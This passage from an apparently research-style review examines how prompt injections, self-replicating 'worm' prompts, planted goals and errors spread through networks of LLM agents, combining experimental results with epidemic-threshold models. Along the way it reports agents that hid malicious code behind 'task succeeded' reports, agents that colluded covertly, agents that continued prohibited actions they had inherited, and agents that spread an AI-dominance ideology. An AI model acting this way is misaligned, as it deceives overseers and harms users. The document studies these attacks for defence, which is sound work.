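The mesh has the most links but is not the worst in any column, so harm did not follow the number of links. On browser tasks, the mesh did better than a single agent. Hagag and colleagues think this is because every agent in their mesh could see the whole request and refuse it, whereas the specialists in a star received only small, innocent-looking steps. The last column covers only 44 harmful desktop tasks, so its differences amount to a few tasks each. The model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles.

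### What arises only between agents

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides the attack surface of agents into seven layers: the model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, coordination between agents, the software supply chain, and governance. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and by how long an attack takes to have its effect, placing some papers in more than one category. Coordination received 15 of the 144 assignments, compared with 32 for the model. These figures measure researchers' attention, not the frequency of attacks, and one person did all the sorting.

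Chu argues that a failure in the coordination layer is a property of the network of interactions, so making each agent safer cannot fully prevent it. The survey describes three kinds of attack in this layer, and they should grow at different rates.

Trust-chain attacks spread like the prompt infection described earlier, through a compromised agent's normal messages. Cryptographic signatures don't help much, because they prove who sent a message, and the compromised agent really did send it. One compromised agent puts every agent it can reach at risk, up to n − 1. Adding this up over all possible starting agents gives the number of reachable pairs.

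Covert collusion takes at least two agents, which coordinate through messages that look harmless. They can hide more information in longer messages. Chu also cites work in which agents coordinated through a series of true statements without hiding anything, so a search for secret codes would not have caught them. One proposed defence looks for suspicious statistical relationships between agents' behaviour. If it had to compare every pair, the defender's work would grow quadratically with the number of agents.

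The success of an attack on a group decision, such as a vote, depends on the share of agents that the attacker controls. To win a simple majority outright, an attacker needs 5 agents out of 9, or 50 out of 99. The number needed grows linearly with the size of the group, so adding agents could make the decision safer, but only if the agents fail independently. Classical methods for reaching agreement despite faulty agents also assume that the number of faulty agents is fixed and known. Chu points out that this assumption fails if one compromised agent can compromise others.

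## What passes from one agent to another

Text sent over an open channel may have no effect. A compromised agent can compromise a second one only if the text arrives, the second agent's model reads it, and that agent acts on it. The attack spreads further only if the second agent also passes the text on in a form that works on a third. In experiments, the chance that an attack passes from one agent to another ranges from 0 to 100%, depending on the model and the route, whereas the quadratic argument assumes that every pathway adds a similar amount of risk.

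### Where an attack stops

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) measured these steps separately by putting a unique code in each malicious instruction and checking how far the code got. In one test, the first agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to a shared memory, and the second agent read the summary and sent a report. The attack succeeded if an agent sent the code out.

| Model | Trials | Code reached shared memory | Code sent out |
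|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

Every model read the instruction in every trial, so the differences arose later, when the first agent wrote its summary. The Claude models left the instruction out, so the second agent never saw it. Whenever the code reached the memory, the attack succeeded. The samples are small, though, and the instructions were undisguised. The two Claude models had no successful attacks in 40 combined trials, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

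How the malicious instruction reached the agent mattered as much as which model the agent used. DeepSeek followed the instruction in all eight trials in which it arrived in a tool's output, but in none of the 24 in which it was already in the agent's memory. A single attack success rate for each model would have hidden this difference.

### How the chance compounds

The transmission probability, p, is the chance that a compromised agent compromises another through one link in the period considered. It is the product of the chances at each step. If the first agent passes the content on 80% of the time, and the second acts on it 60% of the time, p is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

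If an attack crosses each link independently with probability p, it crosses h links in a row with probability p^h. With p = 0.5, it crosses three links with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, or one time in eight.

| p | One link | Two links | Three links | Five links | Ten links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

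Compounding can change how fast exposure grows. Doubling a chain of agents with two-way links from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of reachable pairs, but most of those pairs are far apart. With p = 0.5, the expected number of pairs in which an attack starting at the first agent reaches the second only doubles, from 196 to 396. In a star, no two agents are more than two links apart, and the expected number still grows quadratically, from about 2,500 pairs for 100 agents to about 10,000 for 200. Moltbook is more like the star in this respect, since its agents were only about three steps apart on average.

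The assumption of independence can also fail badly. Suppose half of an attacker's messages work on every copy of a model and the other half work on none. The average p is still 0.5, but an attack now crosses three links half the time instead of one time in eight. In Wang's results, most models either always passed the instruction on or never did, which suggests that groups of identical agents may behave more like this than like a series of coin tosses.

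### Agents that trust each other's reports

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) made the best-known early measurements in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They tested three popular open-source frameworks for building groups of agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They tested AutoGen with three of its methods for deciding which agent acts next, which made five arrangements in total. A user asked the group to look at a web page that an attacker controlled, and the attack succeeded if the group ran a program that would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

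With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the arrangement. Each figure comes from 60 trials that varied the wording of the user's request and the malicious text. When users openly asked the same systems to run such a program, GPT-4o never did, and it refused outright 72% of the time. Standard prompt injections from earlier research also failed almost every time.

The attack worked because it looked like an ordinary error report. Agents in a group constantly report errors and progress to one another, and the orchestrator uses these reports to decide what to do next. The agent that read the page relayed the false report, and the orchestrator then gave the job to an agent that could run code. That agent received what looked like a legitimate order from its own system, which makes it a confused deputy in Trail of Bits' sense.

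It didn't always help when a single agent refused. In one trial, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so another agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In other trials, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious but told the orchestrator only that its task had succeeded.

These percentages are for whole attacks, not single links. If an attack had to cross two links, each with the same probability p, an overall rate of 58% would imply that p is 0.76, and 90% would imply 0.95. The rate depended on the route here too. MetaGPT with GPT-4o ran the program in 90% of trials when the attack came from the web, but in only 8% when it came from a file already on the user's computer.

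Models have become much better at refusing since GPT-4o was released in 2024, but the groups of web agents that Malla and Siby tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still gave away secrets in most trials. The next experiment used a model newer than both.

### Tampering in longer tasks

An attack that fools one agent may still do no harm, because later agents can notice the problem or never use the tampered information. In *How Far Does the Poison Travel?*, Liu, Gai and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The tasks in each pair were the same, except that in the second, one participant had tampered with something it was allowed to control, such as its own description or a result it returned. Each task had 3 to 11 participants.

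In one finance task, a coordinator needs to know whether a batch of payments has been approved. A malicious service describes itself in a way that leads the coordinator to choose it as the source. This counts as local success, but it causes harm only if it changes the decision of the agent handling the payments, which it might not do if that agent checks the approval records first.

Liu and colleagues ran the tasks over A2A and two other agent communication protocols, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). The table gives their results for GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest OpenAI model they tested. The last column covers only attacks that had succeeded locally.

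| Protocol and type of tampering | Local success | Harm after local success |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, all types | 97.6% | 82.8% |
| ANP, all types | 88.8% | 63.5% |
| BCS, all types | 72.2% | 82.0% |
| ANP, content of messages | 89.1% | 12.6% |
| BCS, routing of messages | 48.3% | 100% |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough overall rate of harm. Tampering with the content of ANP messages nearly always worked locally but caused harm about 11% of the time. Tampering with BCS routing worked locally about half as often but caused harm about 48% of the time. A tester who looked only at the first agent would rank these two risks in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues suggest that every later agent can reinterpret or check a message's content, whereas a wrong route takes the task away from the agents that might have caught the problem.

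Later agents stopped attacks by checking the original records, refusing to act without proof of authority and sometimes writing their own scripts to test a suspicious claim. The share of local successes that led to harm varied moderately by model. Averaged over all types of tampering, it was 76% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 80% with MiniMax-M3 and 88% with GLM-5.2.

These rates are high for content that has to pass through several agents. If an attack over A2A had to survive three more handoffs after its local success, a harm rate of 82.8% would imply a 94% chance of surviving each one. But Liu and colleagues didn't vary task length, so their results can't show whether tampering fades over longer tasks. They also used the same model to run the agents and to judge many of the outcomes, so a mistake the agents made could recur in the judging.

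The number of agents an attack passes through is a poor guide to its harm. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that some malicious content travelled four to six hops, or steps from one agent to the next. An attack on the planning agent travelled fewer than two hops because it succeeded by keeping other agents out of the task.

### Infection rates from hop to hop

None of the attacks described so far had to copy itself. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) is an early study of malicious prompts that do copy themselves. For such a prompt, p has to stay high at every hop, including those where another agent infected the sender.

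Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, measured this with a chain of meetings between pairs of agents. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. The researchers infected the first agent by hand. It then met several clean agents in separate conversations of ten turns per agent. After each meeting, the agents lost their chat history and kept only their files. Any newly infected agents then met the next batch of clean agents.

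In one set of tests, the text asked agents to perform actions that ranged from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The researchers had a language model rewrite the texts repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. The table shows how often each kind of infected agent infected its partner, and which agent's behaviour explained the failures. The software loads the settings file into the agent's instructions at every start.

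| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of later infections | Infected its partner | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by hand | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Settings file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

After the first hop, p therefore averages about 0.5, so the chance of getting through three hops is about 0.61 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. Infection rates fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. Most of the texts were copied word for word, and they did not keep losing effectiveness as they spread.

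The last two columns show that infection often failed because the sender never properly tried to pass the text on. Agents that kept the text outside their settings file often ignored it after a restart. Excluding failures due to the sender, the partner became infected 62% of the time in the first row, 71% in the second and 55% in the third. These rates are much closer together than the overall rates, so where the sender stored the text mainly affected whether it passed the text on.

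The model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even the first agent removed the text from its own settings and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its settings file gave it no character or purpose. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so capability alone doesn't predict resistance. The researchers developed the texts mainly against Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, and the ranking might differ for texts developed against other models.

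Two studies of self-spreading attacks on personal agents found comparable or higher rates. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked isolated copies of OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent that stays active and can send messages. An attack counted as successful if it survived a restart, carried out its task and passed itself on. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report chains of three hops in each of three agent frameworks, and one chain that crossed between frameworks. They give few rates, and they compared only two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which are old.

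### What makes p vary

An attack's success depends partly on how many chances the attacker gets. In *AgentWorm*, an infected agent could approach the same target up to three times. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 54% after one approach and 78% after up to three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 90%. With GLM-5, it rose only from 48% to 56%, compared with 86% under independence. Agents that refuse once are evidently likely to refuse again, so repeating the same message helps an attacker less than it would if each attempt were independent.

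Trust in the sender also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded against GLM-5 39% of the time when it came in a message or through a web page, but 90% when it came as a skill, an add-on package from the software's public marketplace. Attacks through skills succeeded at least 87% of the time with four of the five models. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious and substantially lowered infection rates. Microsoft tested attacks on a network of agents and found that an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim, which other agents then supported with convincing but invented evidence. A small fraction of the agents adopted cautious habits that limited the spread of attacks.

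Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the target's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas, and infections almost entirely stopped, even when they tried to develop new texts to infect the warned agents. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the text. But the warning described the kind of attack that followed, and warnings helped Malla and Siby's groups of agents less than their single agents. Having work to do also reduced spread, mostly because infected agents focused on the work and neglected to pass the text on.

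The receiver's role affects both p and the harm that follows. In one framework, Zha and Wang found that switching off an infected agent's permission to send messages stopped it from spreading the attack but left it infected. Without permission to write files, the agent didn't stay infected, though it could still spread the attack. They also showed an agent with few permissions passing an attack to one that could run code, which used its greater permissions to carry it out. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a group with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. When they planted false information in the group's memory, the attack reached the executor's actions in every trial without defences, even though the group included a validator.

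An agent doesn't have to carry out an attack to pass it on. In *AgentWorm*, Kimi-K2.5 carried out the attacker's task in 48% of trials but passed the attack on in 55%, because it sometimes blocked a dangerous command but still sent the attack text to other agents. Counting only agents that do visible harm would miss those that only pass the attack on.

Retelling often weakens an attack. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of up to five hops and found a success rate per hop of 74% when each agent had to write out the text itself, 86% when agents shared a link to a fixed web page, and 96% when they recommended a skill. At those rates, an attack would have a 22%, 47% or 82% chance of getting through all five hops. As agents retold the text, its orders turned into suggestions and its instructions became vaguer.

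Summarising a text doesn't always make it safe, though. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* that hostile material could lose its toxic wording when an agent condensed it into memory. Standard detectors then passed it, but its hostile framing still influenced what the agent wrote. Zha and Wang also optimised texts to survive summarising and report that more of the intent behind them got through, but give no figures.

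Finally, p depends on how long an agent remembers. In *AgentWorm*, the malicious text was still in the agent's settings after five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked. Ordinary memory is less reliable for an attacker. *MemoryDojo* (2026) followed agents with poisoned memories through as many as 60 sessions and found large differences between memory systems. The poison affected tasks on other subjects less often than tasks on the subject it targeted, partly because agents retrieved it less often, but mainly because they were less likely to act on it when they did.

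### Goals, opinions and mistakes

An agent can also influence another by persuasion or example, without giving it an order. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this in a team of six coding agents. They instructed one to spread a view and let it communicate only by direct message. They counted an agent as infected if, at the end, its own notes clearly advocated the view.

The view that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Concern for the welfare of AI systems spread much more widely. GPT-5.4 resisted a harmful ideology in this test but was easy to infect with requests for action in the chain of meetings, so resistance to one kind of influence may be weak evidence of resistance to another.

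Some infected Gemini agents abandoned their work, wrote manifestos and discussed "purging" teammates that had not joined. Truly harmful actions were rare. Views spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which had to persuade the rest. Those that spread well in one hop often failed at the second.

A goal can change as it spreads, which makes p harder to define for a goal than for an instruction to run a program. In some chains of up to ten hops, agents kept infecting one another at the same rate while the view that the researchers had planted faded. A message about American dominance became advice about the software and hardware that the agents ran on. A count of infected agents would not have shown that the later ones no longer held the original view.

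Mistakes can spread without an attacker. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe how small inaccuracies can become a false consensus as cooperating agents build on one another's messages. An agent that checks messages only for malicious instructions would not catch these mistakes.

The evidence on goals is thinner than the evidence on malicious instructions in one important respect, because the *Mind Viruses* experiments did not test whether an agent that had developed a bad goal by itself would try to spread it, or how often it would succeed. The researchers wrote the goal, selected the wording that spread best and told the first agent to promote it. The agents also had little else in their memories and could talk at length, which probably made persuasion easier. In a local imitation of Moltbook, where messages compete with unrelated posts, the researchers' method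 failed to produce a text that spread well by posts alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had been very successful, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents there barely changed in response to one another.

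## When influence spreads through the whole network

An attack that starts with one agent may compromise only a few others or most of the network, depending on the transmission probability p and on how many links each agent has. If attacks stay small, the number of agents an attack compromises doesn't depend on the size of the network, and total influence among n agents grows linearly with n. If attacks can take over a fixed share of the network, total influence grows quadratically.

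### The threshold

Newman solved this problem in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* for diseases that spread through randomly linked populations. The same reasoning works for agents. We assume that links form at random, with mean degree c, and we call the first compromised agent the seed.

1. The seed has c neighbours on average and compromises cp of them.
2. Each of those agents has, on average, c links besides the one that the attack came through. (Following a link tends to lead to a well-connected agent, which in this kind of network exactly makes up for the link already used.) So each compromises another cp agents.
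3. The expected total is cp + (cp)² + (cp)³ + …, which adds up to cp/(1 − cp) if cp is below 1.

The spread threshold is cp = 1. Above it the sum has no limit, and the attack can grow until it runs out of clean agents. Let S be the share of the network that a large outbreak compromises. An agent has, on average, cpS compromised neighbours that pass the attack on to it, and the chance that it has none is e^(−cpS). The share that escapes is 1 − S, so

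S = 1 − e^(−cpS).

Even above the threshold, many attacks die out early. Newman shows that the chance that a single seed starts a large outbreak is also S. The expected number of agents compromised is therefore S × Sn, or S²n.

The total influence in the network is the sum of the expected reach of every possible seed. It equals the expected number of ordered pairs in which an attack starting at the first agent compromises the second. If every agent is equally likely to be the first to go wrong, expected harm is proportional to this number. The table gives total influence for c = 10. When p = 0.05, cp is 0.5 and each seed compromises one other agent on average. When p = 0.2, cp is 2 and S is about 0.80.

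| Agents | Pairs at p = 0.05 | Pairs at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 635,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 million |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 63 million |

Both columns describe the same network with the same number of links. Quadrupling p multiplies the number of pairs by 635 among 1,000 agents, and changes the growth in pairs from linear to quadratic.

The number of pairs doesn't grow as n log n on either side of the threshold. Exactly at the threshold, it grows as n^(4/3), a standard result for random networks. Networks slightly above or below the threshold can also show intermediate growth until they are very large. Measurements of a few such networks might fit n log n well for reasons unrelated to Odlyzko and Tilly's reasoning.

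### Contacts per agent

The formulas contain the mean degree but not the number of possible pairs. If each agent in a network has ten links, adding agents creates many more possible pairs but does not change the threshold.

If every agent can contact every other, and each pair communicates at a fixed rate, then c is n − 1 and the critical value of p is 1/(n − 1). This is 10% for 11 agents and 0.1% for 1,001, so a model that resists 99% of attacks would be safe in the first group but not in the second. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies this to StockAgent, a simulated market in which AI agents trade shares and every agent reads every forum post. The paper calculates from measured success rates for prompt injection that even the most resistant model passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents. The quadratic argument is strongest here, because adding agents makes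 every existing one more dangerous.

The condition that each pair communicates at a fixed rate is essential. Suppose each compromised agent in a complete network of 1,000 writes to only ten others before its owner cleans it up, and 5% of them act on the message. Each compromised agent then compromises 0.5 others on average, and would do the same in a network of a million. Newman considered an extreme case in which p is inversely proportional to the number of links the sender has. Nobody then infects more than one other person on average, so no epidemic is possible.

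However, an agent's normal habits may not be a safe guide to how many others it will contact during an attack. An attacker can instruct an agent that usually writes to ten others to write to everyone it can reach.

A sparse network can also cross the threshold as it grows. In the social networks that Dutta and colleagues compared, mean degree grew on average as n^0.13. A network of agents that followed this pattern, starting at 1,000 agents with ten links each, would cross the threshold at about 51,000 agents if p were 0.06. At a million agents, a large outbreak would compromise 56% of them, although density would have fallen from 1% to about 0.002%.

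### Hubs

Links are rarely spread as evenly as in a random network. Newman's general formula for the critical transmission probability is

p = (sum of k) / (sum of k(k − 1)),

where k is each agent's degree and both sums run over all agents. The second sum grows with the square of the degree, so a few agents with many links can lower the threshold a great deal.

For example, two networks might each have 1,000 agents and 5,000 links. In the first, the links are random and the critical p is 0.1. In the second, 900 agents have five links each and 100 hubs have 55 each. The mean degree is still ten, but the critical p is about 0.03. An attack with p = 0.05 always dies out in the first network, but in the second it can start an outbreak that compromises about two-thirds of the hubs and a tenth of the other agents.

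A more general threshold uses the adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every agent and a 1 wherever two agents have a link. Its largest eigenvalue, written λ₁, measures how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies with each extra step. Suppose that a compromised agent passes an attack over each link at rate β and recovers at rate δ. The threshold is then

β/δ = 1/λ₁,

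a definition that *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) credits to Chakrabarti and colleagues. The proof in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) covers many models of how infections spread, and in all of them the network affects the threshold only through λ₁.

If every agent has d links, λ₁ is d, so in a complete network of n agents it is n − 1. A star of 100 agents has a mean degree just under 2, but its λ₁ is √99, or nearly 10. The hub can pass an attack to 99 others, and each can pass it back, so the number of routes multiplies by 99 every two steps. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that λ₁ is never larger than the highest degree in the network.

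An attack below this threshold dies out, but one above it may still stay small. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* gives the example of a ring, where λ₁ is 2. With p = 0.6 and no reinfection, pλ₁ is 1.2, but the attack can only spread left and right from where it starts, and it stops in each direction the first time it fails to compromise the next agent. It compromises three other agents on average, however large the ring.

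The star, by contrast, has no sharp threshold. With p = 0.05, a star of 1,000 agents has about 2,600 of the pairs counted earlier, and a star of 2,000 has about 10,200. The number of pairs grows almost quadratically, even though p is low and the star has only n − 1 links. The random network with the same p has five times as many links but only 1,000 pairs.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* that some networks have no threshold even without a single central hub. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, so a few nodes have very many links. When the power is between 2 and 3, the average of k² increases without limit as the network grows, and the critical spreading rate falls to zero. They simulated networks of up to 8.5 million nodes and found that the infected share didn't depend on network size.

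But that share can be tiny. For a network with an average of six links per node, their approximate formula is 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate divided by the recovery rate. It gives about 7% for λ = 0.1 and 0.25% for λ = 0.05. They thought this explained why computer viruses of the late 1990s persisted for months but infected few machines. For agents, it would mean that expected influence can grow quadratically and still be small in networks of any realistic size.

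Moltbook has hubs too, but nobody has shown that its degrees follow the power law this result depends on, even up to large values. Some of those hubs are probably spam accounts, which may not pass on what they read.

### Where agents depart from the model

Newman's model assumes that attempts over different links are independent and that nobody catches the disease twice. It allows p to differ between links, as long as the differences are independent. If some agents are better than others at spreading an attack, the chance of a large outbreak may no longer equal the fraction of agents it reaches. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* corrects Newman on this point but confirms the threshold and the size of large outbreaks.

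Suppose half the agents in the p = 0.2 example never pass anything on and the other half pass things on with probability 0.4. A large outbreak still compromises 80% of the network, but a random seed starts one only 40% of the time. The number of pairs among 1,000 agents drops from 635,000 to about 317,000. This number still grows quadratically with the size of the network, but with a smaller constant.

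Copies of one model cause a more serious problem. Suppose 5% of an attacker's messages work on every copy and the other 95% work on none. The average p is 0.05, which should be safe with ten links per agent, but one attack in twenty compromises practically the whole network. The expected number of pairs among 1,000 agents is then about 50,000 instead of 1,000, and it grows with the square of the number of agents. A firm that finds cp below 1 from an average p could therefore underestimate its risk if all its agents share a weakness.

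Assessing each kind of agent separately can also be misleading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example with two kinds of agent. A compromised networked agent compromises, on average, 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. A compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones. An attack would die out within either group alone, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. When the groups are combined, the growth factor is 1.092 (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers), so each generation of the attack is about 9% larger than the last.

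Agents can also be compromised again after a clean-up, unlike people who have become immune. Zhang and colleagues modelled this in *AgentWorm*, assuming that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. Using their measured success rates, they calculated that each infected agent would infect 21 to 32 others before recovering. Even if owners cleaned up half of the infected agents each cycle, 37% to 58% of the population would remain infected. These projections assume that all agents have the same number of contacts and that the success rates from small tests hold throughout.

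The transmission probability p can change during an attack. It may fall with each hop, because text often gets weaker as agents retell it, but it may also rise. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes a coding agent that repaired a failing test by matching it to the code, which changed how likely a fault was to become part of the software. The paper warns that a value of p fitted in one setting may no longer hold after agents adapt.

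### Starting with one agent

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation, *Agent Smith*, in which a malicious image placed in one agent's memory spread through a population of AI agents as they met in pairs. If every infected agent infects a new one in each round, the number of infected agents doubles each time, and 20 rounds are enough to reach a million. In this kind of spread, the time an attack takes grows logarithmically with the number of agents, but the number it reaches does not.

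In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to real agents. They gave one of five agents a random codeword, let the group exchange messages for five rounds, and counted how many agents repeated it. They ran 20 trials for each topology. In their model, the number of agents repeating the word initially grows if the chance of passing it along a link in a given round, multiplied by λ₁, exceeds the rate at which agents drop it.

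| Topology | Fitted chance per link and round | λ₁ | Final share with codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0 | 92% |
| Complete network | 0.37 | 4 | 98% |

The chain shows a limit of the eigenvalue rule. No route in a one-way chain returns to its start, so λ₁ is zero and the rule predicts no growth. The codeword still reached almost every agent because it needed only four successful steps. For a group this small, the chance of crossing each link is a better guide to spread than the threshold.

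The fitted chance was also much lower in the complete network than in the chain. If agents with more correspondents generally give less attention to each message, p would fall as c rises, and the threshold would be less sensitive to n than the argument about complete networks implies. Three topologies with five agents each are too few to establish that pattern, particularly since the fit might be less reliable when the word spreads within a round or two.

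In star networks built with CrewAI and LangGraph, two commercial-style frameworks, an error planted in the central manager reached every agent. The same error planted in a worker had an infection rate of 16% with CrewAI and 10% with LangGraph. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim, it usually failed to corrupt the group's final result. When they presented it as company policy, it corrupted the result in at least 85% of runs with every framework except CrewAI, where it did so in 32% to 52%.

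The agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) had no direct links. Each was a personal assistant with a private memory, and content passed between assistants only when their users exchanged files. An infected file contained instructions for the assistant to remember an attacker's goal and to send every new file through the attacker's web service, which added a new copy of the attack. The next assistant to read that file could then become infected.

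The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 agents. Each simulation started with one infected file. They also ran three groups of 30 agents, which started with three infected files. For the 30-agent groups, the last column below shows the average number of agents infected by each agent that was itself infected early.

| Model | Infected, 3–12 agents | Infected, 30 agents | Infected by each early case |
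|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

All four models were above the threshold at first. The estimates are rough because each comes from three runs and 19 to 30 early cases. One agent that infected 19 others accounts for much of Kimi's high figure.

The main limit on the spread was how often clean assistants read infected files. When a clean assistant read a file, the file was infected only 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. After reading an infected file, a clean assistant adopted the goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the larger groups, the number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, instead of doubling early on as simple epidemic models predict.

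A few agents did most of the spreading. In the larger groups, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, and the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. One file directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps and led to 22 of that run's 30 infections.

Two of the model's usual assumptions failed in these runs. Infected assistants did not recover, because the goal stayed in their memories with no measurable decay over up to 15 time steps. And when an assistant resisted infection, the source remained. In one run, the first assistant to read an infected file never adopted the goal, but three others later read the same file, and their infections led to most of the outbreak.

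The attacker's web service probably made the spread worse. In a version of the experiment without it, infected assistants using DeepSeek-V4-Flash left the attack out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. Goals that threatened security spread less than the mix of mostly harmless goals in the table, infecting 27% of agents in the smaller groups with GPT-5.6 Luna.

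Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The attacker sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, stopping only when agents reached their action limits.

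Each agent in that test forwarded the message to only one other. Even if every attempt succeeds, such an attack is exactly at the threshold and reaches one more agent per step. If the message had told each agent to forward it to two others, the number of copies could have doubled at each step until there were no new targets. The test shows that a chain can sustain itself on a live platform, but it involved only one small group, so it is weak evidence of how far an attack would spread among all the agents there.

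### Where the first compromised agent comes from

A collective failure can start without an attacker. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent divide such failures into three processes: one agent goes wrong by accident, others adopt its behaviour, and some of them correct themselves or someone stops them. The expected number of new cases per affected agent is d × q, where d is the number of times it passes its work or messages to others before it recovers and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour.

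The researchers tested adoption with 20 scenarios in which an agent took over unfinished work. A modified model with weakened safeguards had started a prohibited action, and the new agent received that model's history with the instruction to continue. Agents on ordinary tasks did harm in 0% to 5% of cases. Agents that inherited the history carried out the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers openly asked for the same action.

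An affected agent would need 2.5 handoffs before recovery to reach the threshold if q were 0.4, and just over one if q were 0.95. But the experiment covered only one handoff, in an especially favourable form, with the harmful action ready to execute. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the second agent would pass the behaviour on, and they say the one-step rates can't be used to measure outbreak potential.

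Even rare accidents can start a spread in a large population. If an agent goes wrong once in a million decisions, and 1,000 agents each make 1,000 decisions a day, there is a 63% chance of at least one case on any given day. Ten thousand agents would produce ten cases a day on average. Below the threshold, each case stays small, so total harm grows linearly with the number of agents. Above it, a larger population has both more cases and more agents for each case to reach.

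The Hugging Face incident might be an example of such a spread, but the evidence is unclear. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 taking part in the attack. They note that outsiders don't know how the agents first found the board. Agents may have told one another about it, or many may have found it independently while working on similar tasks. Independent discovery has no threshold, and the number of participants would increase roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

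### Influence that needs a minority

In the models so far, one message from one agent can be enough, but changing an established convention may take many agents acting together. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, using a game in which pairs of agents try to choose the same one of two words. They started most of the agents in agreement on one word, had the rest always choose the other, and measured how many of these committed agents it took to change the convention.

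The simulations of large populations used simple policies extracted from four language models instead of calling the models each time. With 10,000 agents and very uneven numbers of links, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they occupied the positions with the fewest links. An attacker would need about 300 agents in the best positions or 3,500 in the worst.

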